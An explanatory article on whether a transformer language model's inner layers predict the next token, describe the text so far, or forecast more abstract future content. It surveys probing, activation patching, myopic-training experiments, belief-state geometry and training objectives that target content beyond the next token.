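# Do the inner layers of a transformer predict abstract content, or only the next token?

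## What an inner layer holds, and three ways to read it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The network is a series of layers, each of which processes the numbers produced by the one before it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Training adjusts the whole network so that the last layer's output matches real text more closely. It sets no target for the layers in between, so nobody decided in advance what they should contain.

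Researchers have proposed three accounts of what the inner layers hold. The layers may hold rough versions of the final prediction. They may hold a description of the text so far, from which the last layers work out a prediction. Or they may already hold a prediction of something broader than the next word, such as a topic or the kind of object about to appear, or of a word several places ahead.

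### From text to probabilities

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which extend a text from left to right with a single stack of layers and lack the separate encoder that the original transformer used for translation. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, as the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist explains in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*.

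From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The dispute is about intermediate states, which are the values of the residual stream at one position after an inner layer.

If each word in the invented, unfinished sentence "She poured the tea into a porcelain" is one token, the model keeps seven vectors and must predict the eighth word from the vector at "porcelain". At the start, that vector reflects only the word "porcelain". Information about the tea has to come from another position, and only attention can bring it.

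An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current position and a key from that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets a weight for each position, and the head adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) follows the attention block and works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of such models, describes attention as mainly routing information between positions and the feed-forward block as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

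Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation inside the layers and the signals that mark word order, one layer computes

$$a_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\big), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = a_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

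$$p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{L})\big).$$

To write text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

The layers' contribution is easiest to see by removing them. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, such a model can learn which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". After "porcelain", it would spread probability over vases, dolls, tiles and cups, even if the earlier text had mentioned pouring.

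*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes the full computation as a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information moves up and to the right, never back to an earlier word. An intermediate state at "tea" can therefore contribute to predicting the word right after "tea" and, through attention, to the predictions made at "porcelain" and beyond.

Training compares only the top row of this grid with a target. If the real text continues with "cup", the error at "porcelain" is $-\log p(\text{cup})$, and the same calculation applies at every other position. Corrections derived from these errors reach the inner layers, but they don't specify what a middle state should look like. Nostalgebraist's post illustrates this with a hypothetical model in which each layer first rotates its input vector by some arbitrary amount and then performs the same computation as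 before. The model would keep all the information, but applying the unembedding to its middle states would produce nonsense.

### Three readings of a middle layer

Under the **iterative inference** reading, every layer holds a guess at the next token and refines it. At "porcelain", a middle layer should give "cup" a weak score, perhaps still below "vase", and later layers should raise it. Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate state, and proposed a strong version of this reading, in which the model mostly "thinks in predictive space" and turns each input into a provisional output almost at once.

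The idea is older than language models of this size. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) studied image networks that also add each layer's output to a running sum. They suggested that a group of successive layers estimates the same features repeatedly, with less error each time, and opposed the common practice of treating every layer as a new and more abstract level. In their version, the layers refine features, which need not be predictions of anything.

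Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied the idea to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the measure of error. If $F_j$ is what the next block adds to the state $h^j$, and if these additions are small, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h^{L}) \approx \mathcal{L}(h^{\ell}) + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h^{j}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h^{j})}{\partial h^{j}}.$$

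Here $\mathcal{L}(h^{\ell})$ is the loss that would result if the output stage were applied directly to the intermediate state. Each later block contributes one term, which is negative when the block's addition points in a direction that lowers the loss. Training reduces the total, so it favours blocks that each move the state in such a direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that the argument also applies to transformers, since it needs only the additive form.

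The argument has merit, but a block can also write into the state a fact that a later block needs, without changing the immediate loss. The first block's term in the sum is then zero, the later block's term is large, and the total still falls. An addition can also write a new feature or erase an old one, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explicitly allow in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. The additive structure therefore doesn't ensure that the model preserves information and refines it step by step, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) takes it to do so.

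In the more traditional picture, **feature building**, inner layers represent the text so far, and only late layers turn that representation into a prediction. At "porcelain", a middle layer would encode that the sentence has reached a slot for a noun, that the material is ceramic, and that the scene is domestic. It need not encode "cup" at all. The idea comes from work on image networks, where early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. Csordás and colleagues frame the choice between feature building and refinement as a question about depth. They ask whether extra layers combine features into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kind of computation over more steps.

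On the third reading, **abstract prediction**, inner layers predict properties of the coming text that are more abstract than single tokens. The middle state at "porcelain" would encode a prediction that a drinking vessel is about to be named and that the scene will continue, perhaps with someone handing the tea to a guest. The choice between "cup", "mug" and "teacup" would remain open until later.

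The theoretical case for this reading rests on what a good predictor has to keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from the theory of optimal prediction, which treats text as the output of a process with hidden states. An optimal predictor uses everything it has read to assign a probability to each hidden state, and updates these probabilities with each token. Together the probabilities form its belief state, which determines its forecast for all the text to come. Two passages might give the same next-token distribution, with "cup" equally likely after both, but different belief states because one leads into a tea party and the other into an auction catalogue.

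All three readings can be true of the same network. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls iterative inference and the view of a model as specialised parts "non-competing" hypotheses, and Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a sequence of stages in which the network works on features before it works on predictions. Feature building and abstract prediction are also hard to separate in principle, because a belief state both summarises the past and forecasts what comes next. For example, "domestic scene" describes the sentence about the tea and probably the sentence after it.

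### What it means to call a layer a predictor

Some of the disagreement is about what "predictor" means. Calling an inner layer a predictor may mean that it is one *by training*, that is, it was trained by comparing its output with a target of its own. No inner layer is trained this way in the ordinary training of a decoder-only transformer. A researcher can attach a small readout to layer 20 and train it to predict the next token, but this trains only the readout and leaves the layer unchanged.

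A layer may instead be a predictor *by content*, meaning that its states carry information about text that has yet to appear. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because states can carry that information without helping to produce the text, just as a barometer carries information about tomorrow's rain without causing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the examples of a model that always writes the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Anyone could read many future tokens from either model's states, though neither task requires looking ahead.

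The strongest claim is that a layer is a predictor *by use*, meaning that the model uses a representation of later text to produce that text. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this planning. The representation must cause the model to write the later word, and it must also shape the words leading up to it. In their example, a model completes "The capital of Texas is". It may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would still write "is", because that word doesn't depend on knowing the capital. The representation would therefore meet only the first condition.

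### Present, decodable, used

A similar distinction applies to any content, past or future. Information is *present* in a state if the state varies with it. This condition is easy to meet because the residual stream starts from the token itself and, as Elhage and colleagues note, whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. The vector also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so layers can write to separate parts of it, including parts that barely affect the unembedding's output.

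Information is *decodable* if some reader can extract it. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a chosen property from intermediate states. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the state, $W$ and $b$ are parameters learned from labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a class. To test for the domestic scene, researchers would collect states from many sentences, label each sentence as domestic or not, train the probe on some of the states and test it on the rest.

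A probe may work out the next word itself rather than read it from the state. Suppose attention has copied "tea" to the position of "porcelain". A probe trained to name the next word can learn that tea and porcelain together mean "cup", so its success could be mistaken for evidence of a forecast inside the model even if the state held only two facts about the past. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, raise the same worry about rhyming verse, where a state at the end of a line may encode the rhyme merely because attention has copied in the word that the next line must rhyme with. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels. If a probe scores nearly as well on the random labels, its score reflects its own capacity and reveals little about the state. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), even a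 sound score establishes only that information is available, not how much that information shapes the state.

Information is *used* if the output depends on it, and to find that out one has to interfere. An intervention changes an intermediate state during a run to see what changes in the output. One kind removes something. If a probe has found that a property lies along a direction $w$, the researcher can subtract that component,

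$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w,$$

and let the later layers continue from $\tilde{h}$. Another kind, activation patching, copies a state from one run into another. Run the model on "She put the roses into a porcelain", save the middle state at "porcelain", and insert it at the same place in the run about tea. If "vase" now overtakes "cup", later layers were relying on something in that state.

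Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that the output may stay the same after information is removed even if the model was using it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A successful patch of a whole state shows which location matters, but not which content there affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues for testing both whether probes can read information from a state and whether that same state affects the output, since readable information may have no effect and a state may affect the output even when probes read little from it.

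### Splitting up the claim of growing abstraction

According to a popular summary of deep networks, content becomes more abstract and more semantically complete with every layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical version of this belief, in which earlier layers capture only low-level cues, so a good representation of a text should be taken from the end of the network. Here, a property is more abstract the more changes of wording it survives. For example, replacing "cup" with "mug" changes the token but keeps the meaning "drinking vessel".

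The summary combines several claims that could be true or false independently. One is that abstraction rises with every layer. A long plateau would refute this, and Greff and colleagues would expect one, with many layers working at the same level before the network moves to another. They note that the one-to-one match between layers and levels was only ever an implicit assumption. Computing a single concept may take many steps.

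Abstraction might peak before the final layer, because the final state has to distinguish "cup" from "mug" and from every other token, down to spelling and capital letters, and a summary of the scene isn't enough for that. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) places abstract linguistic information in the intermediate layers and describes next-token prediction as drawing on it afterwards. But a peak in the middle would be equally consistent with feature building and abstract prediction.

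Those two readings differ on whether the abstract content is about the past text or the coming text. Sentences like the one about the tea are poor tests, because both readings predict the same content there. A better test is a sentence where the predictions differ, such as "She had never liked tea, so she poured herself a". A middle layer that describes the text so far should strongly represent tea and someone's dislike of it, while one that forecasts should already favour other drinks, before any later layer has settled on "coffee".

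## What next-token training asks of the inner layers

Whether a middle layer learns to represent coffee before the model has to predict the word depends on what training rewards. Training sets no target for the layer itself, but it bases every change to the layer's weights on the model's errors in predicting particular tokens.

### How errors on later tokens reach an inner layer

Let $\mathcal{L}_j$ be the error in predicting the next token at position $j$. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of these errors over all positions. Training computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, a list of how much the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

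A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, simplify the derivation by imagining that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. Attention looks only backwards, so the copy at position $i$ can affect the errors at $i$ and at later positions, but no earlier ones. The sum over all copies is

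$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}_j .$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward work at position $i$ that helps predict token $i+1$, and those with $j>i$ reward work at position $i$ that helps predict later tokens. For the seven tokens of "She poured the tea into a porcelain", the sum has 7 terms with $j=i$ and 21 with $j>i$, though more terms don't necessarily mean a stronger signal.

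Suppose a model is trained on a sentence in which "tea" is followed by "into" and, later, by "porcelain cup". At "tea", a middle layer writes "hot drink" into the residual stream. This hardly helps the model predict "into", but an attention head at "porcelain" can copy it and raise the score of "cup". Backpropagation then carries the prediction error at "porcelain" back through that head to adjust the weights that produced "hot drink" at "tea".

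The effect on a single state has the same form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} + \sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial h_i^{\ell}} .$$

For the final state, $\ell = L$, the sum over later errors is zero, because only the unembedding reads that vector. Every state below it also feeds the attention of at least one more layer, so it can affect later tokens. Training therefore shapes the final state only to predict token $i+1$, but shapes the inner states to help predict the tokens after it as well. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, derive the same split and describe it as two jobs, predicting the next token and storing state, that compete for one vector.

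Training rewards a state only to a limited extent for helping to predict later tokens. Later positions have access to more of the text and can attend to "tea" directly, so training doesn't reward the state at "porcelain" for storing information that a later position can get just as easily.

### Whether this makes an inner layer a next-token predictor

People who accept this derivation can still disagree about the label. One objection is that an inner layer has no fixed target token. Training adjusts its weights to help predict any later token, and a name at the start of a story may help far more in predicting the sentences that mention it again than in predicting the word right after it. States at position $i$ still lean towards token $i+1$ because they draw on more recent text than states at earlier positions, and states at position $i+1$ come too late to help predict that token. Nothing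 else about an inner layer's training singles out the next token.

Someone who thinks the inner layers predict only the next token can reply that every correction to the weights starts from an error in predicting a next token. If the state at "tea" helps predict "cup" later on, training reinforces that help only because "cup" is the next token after "porcelain". Likewise, training reinforces a forecast of a topic or a scene only if it raises the probability of a token that actually comes next in the text.

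The reply is right about where the training signal comes from, and it rules out the idea that training rewards abstract forecasts for their own sake. But next-token prediction is the objective of the whole network, and a part can serve that objective by doing something different, just as a plant's roots help it reproduce without making seeds.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument about people. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers. The essay's example from a language model is Anthropic's Claude deciding where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so this decision is next-token prediction. Researchers found that the model represents the number of characters on the current line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space,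 and rotates these curves to compare lengths. The training objective evidently doesn't determine what form the computation takes. However, the example isn't evidence that the inner layers predict abstract content, because a character count describes text that is already there.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The terms with $j>i$ allow a model to prepare for later tokens, but they don't establish that it does, because states can be useful later without preparation. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why states are useful later. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that is useless for predicting that position's next token but useful later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions need.

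To separate them, Wu and colleagues train models "myopically". Each position can still attend to all earlier ones, and the forward computation stays the same, but training doesn't propagate the error at one position back into the states at earlier positions. This removes the terms with $j>i$ and therefore the incentive to pre-cache. The *myopia gap*, the difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, measures how much pre-caching helps. Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure leads to a myopic model, but only under conditions that real networks don't meet, such as strong convexity (a loss surface shaped like a single bowl).

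They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

The model repeats the current number when the switch is off and needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. The efficient method for a two-layer model is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in the first layer, although the output at that position never uses it, and add up ten stored values in the second. A model that hasn't stored these values must compute a complicated function of ten numbers in one layer.

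At $p=0.1$, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.016 and the myopic model 0.97. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. At $p=0.01$, a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary model still stored it and reached a loss of 0.096, while the myopic model reached 1.10.

Probes support this account. After the first layer of the ordinary model, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers. The numbers and their sines have almost no linear relationship, so the probe can't have computed the sine by itself.

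Ordinary text gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens, once in the usual way and once myopically. The losses were 3.28 and 3.40. A third version, which could not use earlier positions at all, had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore lowers the loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, about 94%, without any incentive to prepare for later tokens, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all the benefit of context at this size.

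A small gap doesn't prove that the ordinary model isn't pre-caching, since pre-caching might hurt its prediction of the next token about as much as it helps later predictions. To check, they trained another model to predict only the next token at each position while reading past states from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model was sacrificing only about 0.02 at each position to help later ones.

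In the Pythia family of language models, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. These runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of what they had learned. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves few later tokens for preparation to help with. Both choices would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. The trend is still a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 result holds for much larger models.

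### Features that are useless where they appear

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another way a state can acquire content that its own next token doesn't need, which they call *circuit sharing*. All positions share the same weights, so a feature that training develops where it is useful will also appear where it isn't. For example, a feature for "inside a recipe" might help to predict the word after "add" and then also appear at every "the", without any forecasting.

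For any one state, they split the gradient into three parts. The direct part passes through the state to the error at that state's position, the pre-cached part passes through it to errors at later positions, and the shared part bypasses it. They then train a model twice with the same starting weights and data. During the second run, they measure at each step how far each part moves the model towards a feature that the finished model contains.

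One of the toy tasks requires pre-caching. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer model can solve the task only if its first layer marks every token that comes right after an "A", even though these marks don't help it predict tokens in the random half. Myopic models failed to learn the task.

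The balance was different in a more complex case, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier studies had found the state of the board in its inner layers, with some gaps. Rofin and colleagues compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Probes read the irrelevant squares less well, and the difference grew in deeper layers. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part of the gradient had no effect distinguishable from zero, the pre-cached part had a small positive effect (a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale), and the shared part had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91). Most of the support for this seemingly useless knowledge came from shared weights, which a probe alone would not have revealed.

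With children's stories, they found a far bigger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had. Small ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53, while myopic ones reached 3.29. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally readable in both, so simple syntax doesn't depend on pre-caching. However, a feature for how far into the story a token was depended on pre-caching.

The tiny models had the larger gap, 0.76 against 0.12, which doesn't fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with model size. The studies also used different data and cut the training signal differently. An attention head computes a key and a value from each earlier state, and the value is the information it copies. Wu and colleagues block the correction to the earlier state but still train the weights that produce keys and values from it. Rofin and colleagues describe a block placed after the keys and values are computed,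 which also removes most of the training for those weights. That would weaken attention itself and could explain part of the larger gap.

They also examined the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. It was too expensive to retrain, so they removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later predictions. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens were unusually often related to code and other formal text, and so were features that mattered almost only for the next token.

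Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to read tokens up to five places ahead from the model's states. If readable future tokens came from pre-caching, the map should rely on the features with large later effects, but it relied on those features less than on the others. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result counts against pre-caching as the source of the readable tokens, but it doesn't exclude preparation that such a map would miss. For example, the model could track open brackets in a program, which constrains later tokens without determining exactly what they are.

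If one vector has to serve both the next token and later ones, the two uses may interfere, and separating them should help. Monea and colleagues therefore designed a model that processes an extra "predict" token after every real token. All later positions can use the states at the real tokens. The states at the extra tokens produce the predictions, and later positions can use them only within a short window.

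With 53 million parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 compared with a standard transformer, and with 1.68 billion by 0.068. The authors interpret the growth as a sign that separation matters more at larger scales. However, they also tested a control in which the model gets the same extra step but uses the extra token for both jobs. Separation beat this control by about 0.02 at all five sizes they tested, so the growth seems to come from the additional computation. That 0.02 matches what GPT-2 gave up for later tokens in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, though the two designs are too different for the match to mean much. Both results suggest that the two jobs do compete, but only mildly.

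### Histories with the same next token and different futures

These experiments measure how much preparation takes place. The theory of belief states specifies what an ideal predictor would have to prepare. Shai and colleagues illustrate it with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever.

If a reader joins at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1, these must be the fixed pair, because a random 0 is always followed by another 0. The next token is therefore a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the one after it is certainly 0.

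Suppose the reader sees 1 and then 0. The 0 may be the random bit, in which case a fixed 0 and a 1 will follow. Or it may be the fixed 0, in which case a 1 and a random bit will follow. Both cases are equally likely, so the next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the token after that is 1 with a probability of three quarters. The two histories therefore give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it.

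An ideal predictor keeps them apart through its belief state. If the row vector $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the chance of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing $x$ changes $\eta$ to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

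A recurrent network, which passes a single state from one token to the next, must preserve such differences or make errors later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker for a transformer, because a later position can attend to the original tokens and compute the difference then. They hypothesize that the layers at each position, taken together, still hold all the information relevant to future tokens.

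To test it, they trained small transformers on artificial processes and fitted a linear map from the network's states to the ideal belief states. In a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered it from the final layer. This result is consistent with both readings, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the beliefs.

The more informative process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The final layer did not represent the pattern of beliefs linearly, but the pattern appeared when the researchers joined the states of all layers into one vector. The distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly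 matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

The network thus held distinctions that its last layer no longer showed, as one would expect, since only the unembedding uses that layer's output. But no single inner layer showed the full pattern either. Joining the layers also gives the linear map several times as many numbers to work with, which makes a good fit easier. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these patterns to update its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers part of a mechanism, with a theory of how attention alters the ideal updates.

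The effect also appears in language models that weren't trained specifically on such processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests existing language models on sequences from 40 hidden-state processes. At each layer, researchers fitted probes on 1,000 positions and tested them on another 4,000. The probes recovered more about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could account for, and the surplus was larger for processes where theory predicts a larger one. This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches models to track more than the next token, at least for sequences governed by a few hidden states.

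Nobody can write down the true hidden states for natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar patterns exist for things like the type of discourse or the role of a word in a sentence. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could keep only a compressed version.

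A belief state is both a description and a prediction, so finding one doesn't settle whether the network works on a description first and a prediction later. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), in transformers trained on random walks with constraints, one stage computes a summary of the walk that is sufficient for prediction, and a later stage turns the summary into probabilities. Variants of the task shared the same summary. This fits feature building, with a description that already contains everything needed for the prediction.

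### Depth adds no information about the text

People sometimes say that deeper layers contain more information. For the states of a whole passage, this can't be true. Write $H^{\ell}$ for the states at all positions after layer $\ell$, $X$ for the text so far and $F$ for the text to come. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's states and fixed weights, without looking at the text again. If $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, then

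$$I(F;H^{\ell}) \le I(F;H^{\ell-1}) \le I(F;X).$$

A layer can preserve or lose information that the text gives about its continuation, but can't add any. The same is true of information about the text so far.

When attention copies information from "tea" to the position of "porcelain", it increases the information at that position but not the total for the sentence. The layers can also make information easier to read, just as sorting a pile of receipts makes one easier to find without adding any.

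Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce the same final state at the last position, so transformers lose very little information about their input. "Almost never" here means that the set of weights that would cause such a collision has probability zero.

The proof has three steps. First, a transformer with smooth activation functions is a real-analytic function of its weights, and so is the distance between the states of two given texts. This distance is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Second, for any two texts, one can construct weights that give them different states, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different states with probability one. Third, a step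 of gradient descent can't move a set of weights with positive volume into the measure-zero set where the states are the same, so the states still differ with probability one after any finite number of training steps.

If the final state identifies the text, then so do the states at each earlier layer, because the model computes the final state from them. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions by comparing the last-position states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They found none at any layer. They then appended every word in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

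They even recovered the text from the states at every position in one layer. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, then does the same for each later token. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 passages, each 20 tokens long. A single final state should in principle be enough, but they offer no efficient method for that case.

The result depends on exact differences that may be tiny. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states in the sample were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Differences between texts grew with depth, but these are absolute distances, which would also grow if all the vectors got longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that such models are invertible only for the kind of inputs they actually receive, and not in the strict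 mathematical sense, because arbitrary inputs to their components can share an output.

This changes the interpretation of the belief-state experiments. The last layer of the small transformer may have kept the distinctions it stopped displaying, but in a form that a linear map could not convert into beliefs. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that information is missing, as Nikolaou and colleagues note. By the same reasoning, showing that an inner state contains the whole text, or everything the text implies about its future, doesn't favor any of the three readings. Choosing between them requires evidence about what the layers make easy to read and what the model uses.

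### Models with a target beyond the next token

If next-token training alone produced good forecasts in the inner layers, adding an explicit target beyond the next token should help little. Several groups have tried adding one.

The simplest alternative to next-token training is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) attached several output heads to a shared network and trained each to predict a token at a different distance. The heads all use the same internal state, so that state has to carry information about later tokens as well as the next one. Their model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of programming tasks, than a comparable model trained only on next-token prediction. The benefit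 increased with model size.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used an internal state as a training target. During training, a small additional network receives the transformer's final state at one position and the real next token, and predicts the final state at the next position. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the state must be a belief state, so one can generate the rest of the text from it by repeatedly decoding a token and using that token to update the state. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't force a position to store the relevant past in one vector.

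They compared the objectives on several tasks. One used 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. In another, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table gives some of their results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Test | Next token only | Several tokens | Next state |
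|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Manhattan: valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Countdown: problems solved, looking 8 steps ahead in training | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Text: average accuracy on standard benchmarks | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| Text: perplexity | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

A model trained only to predict the next token never chose an illegal turn on familiar routes through Manhattan, but it got lost more often after detours. It had learned to choose legal turns without learning a fully consistent map. Although the city has only 4,580 intersections, the model's internal states spread over about 160 effective dimensions, compared with 53 for the model that predicted its own next state.

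A task with star-shaped graphs shows how plain next-token training can fail to teach a model to plan. Several arms lead out from a centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first step is hard, because the model must find out which arm contains the end point. After that, each node has just one neighbour further out. During training the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can get every later step right by looking up that neighbour, and it learns nothing about the first step from doing so. Teoh and colleagues report that models trained to predict the next state solved nearly all such graphs in all three sizes they tried, while models trained with plain next-token or multi-token prediction did not.

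Other designs define "higher-level" differently. LLM-JEPA (2025) adds an objective of predicting the embedding of code from the embedding of a matching text description. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that this method yields significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks but needs naturally paired data. Because the target is another version of the same content, the gains indicate that plain training doesn't fully separate meaning from wording, but they have little bearing on forecasts of later text. *ER-JEPA* (2026) extends the method by reusing past training examples.

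Meta's Large Concept Models (2024) predict an embedding of the next sentence instead of the next token. Because they change both the unit of output and the training target, comparing them with ordinary models can't isolate what the inner layers of ordinary models lack.

In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a model produces a series of internal steps before it outputs a token, and training compares those steps with the real tokens further ahead. This worked better than predicting all of those tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) cites two other designs from 2026 that use discrete concepts and summaries of future text as targets.

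Taken at face value, the gains imply that plain training fails to teach foresight where an early choice determines everything and the later tokens are easy. They imply much less for ordinary text, where predicting the next state raised average accuracy by only 0.39 percentage points and made perplexity slightly worse. At this model size, whatever plain training omits there has little effect on standard benchmarks. The programming results suggest that the omission may matter more in larger models and in formal text. Formal text is also where Rofin and colleagues found features with unusually strong effects on later tokens.

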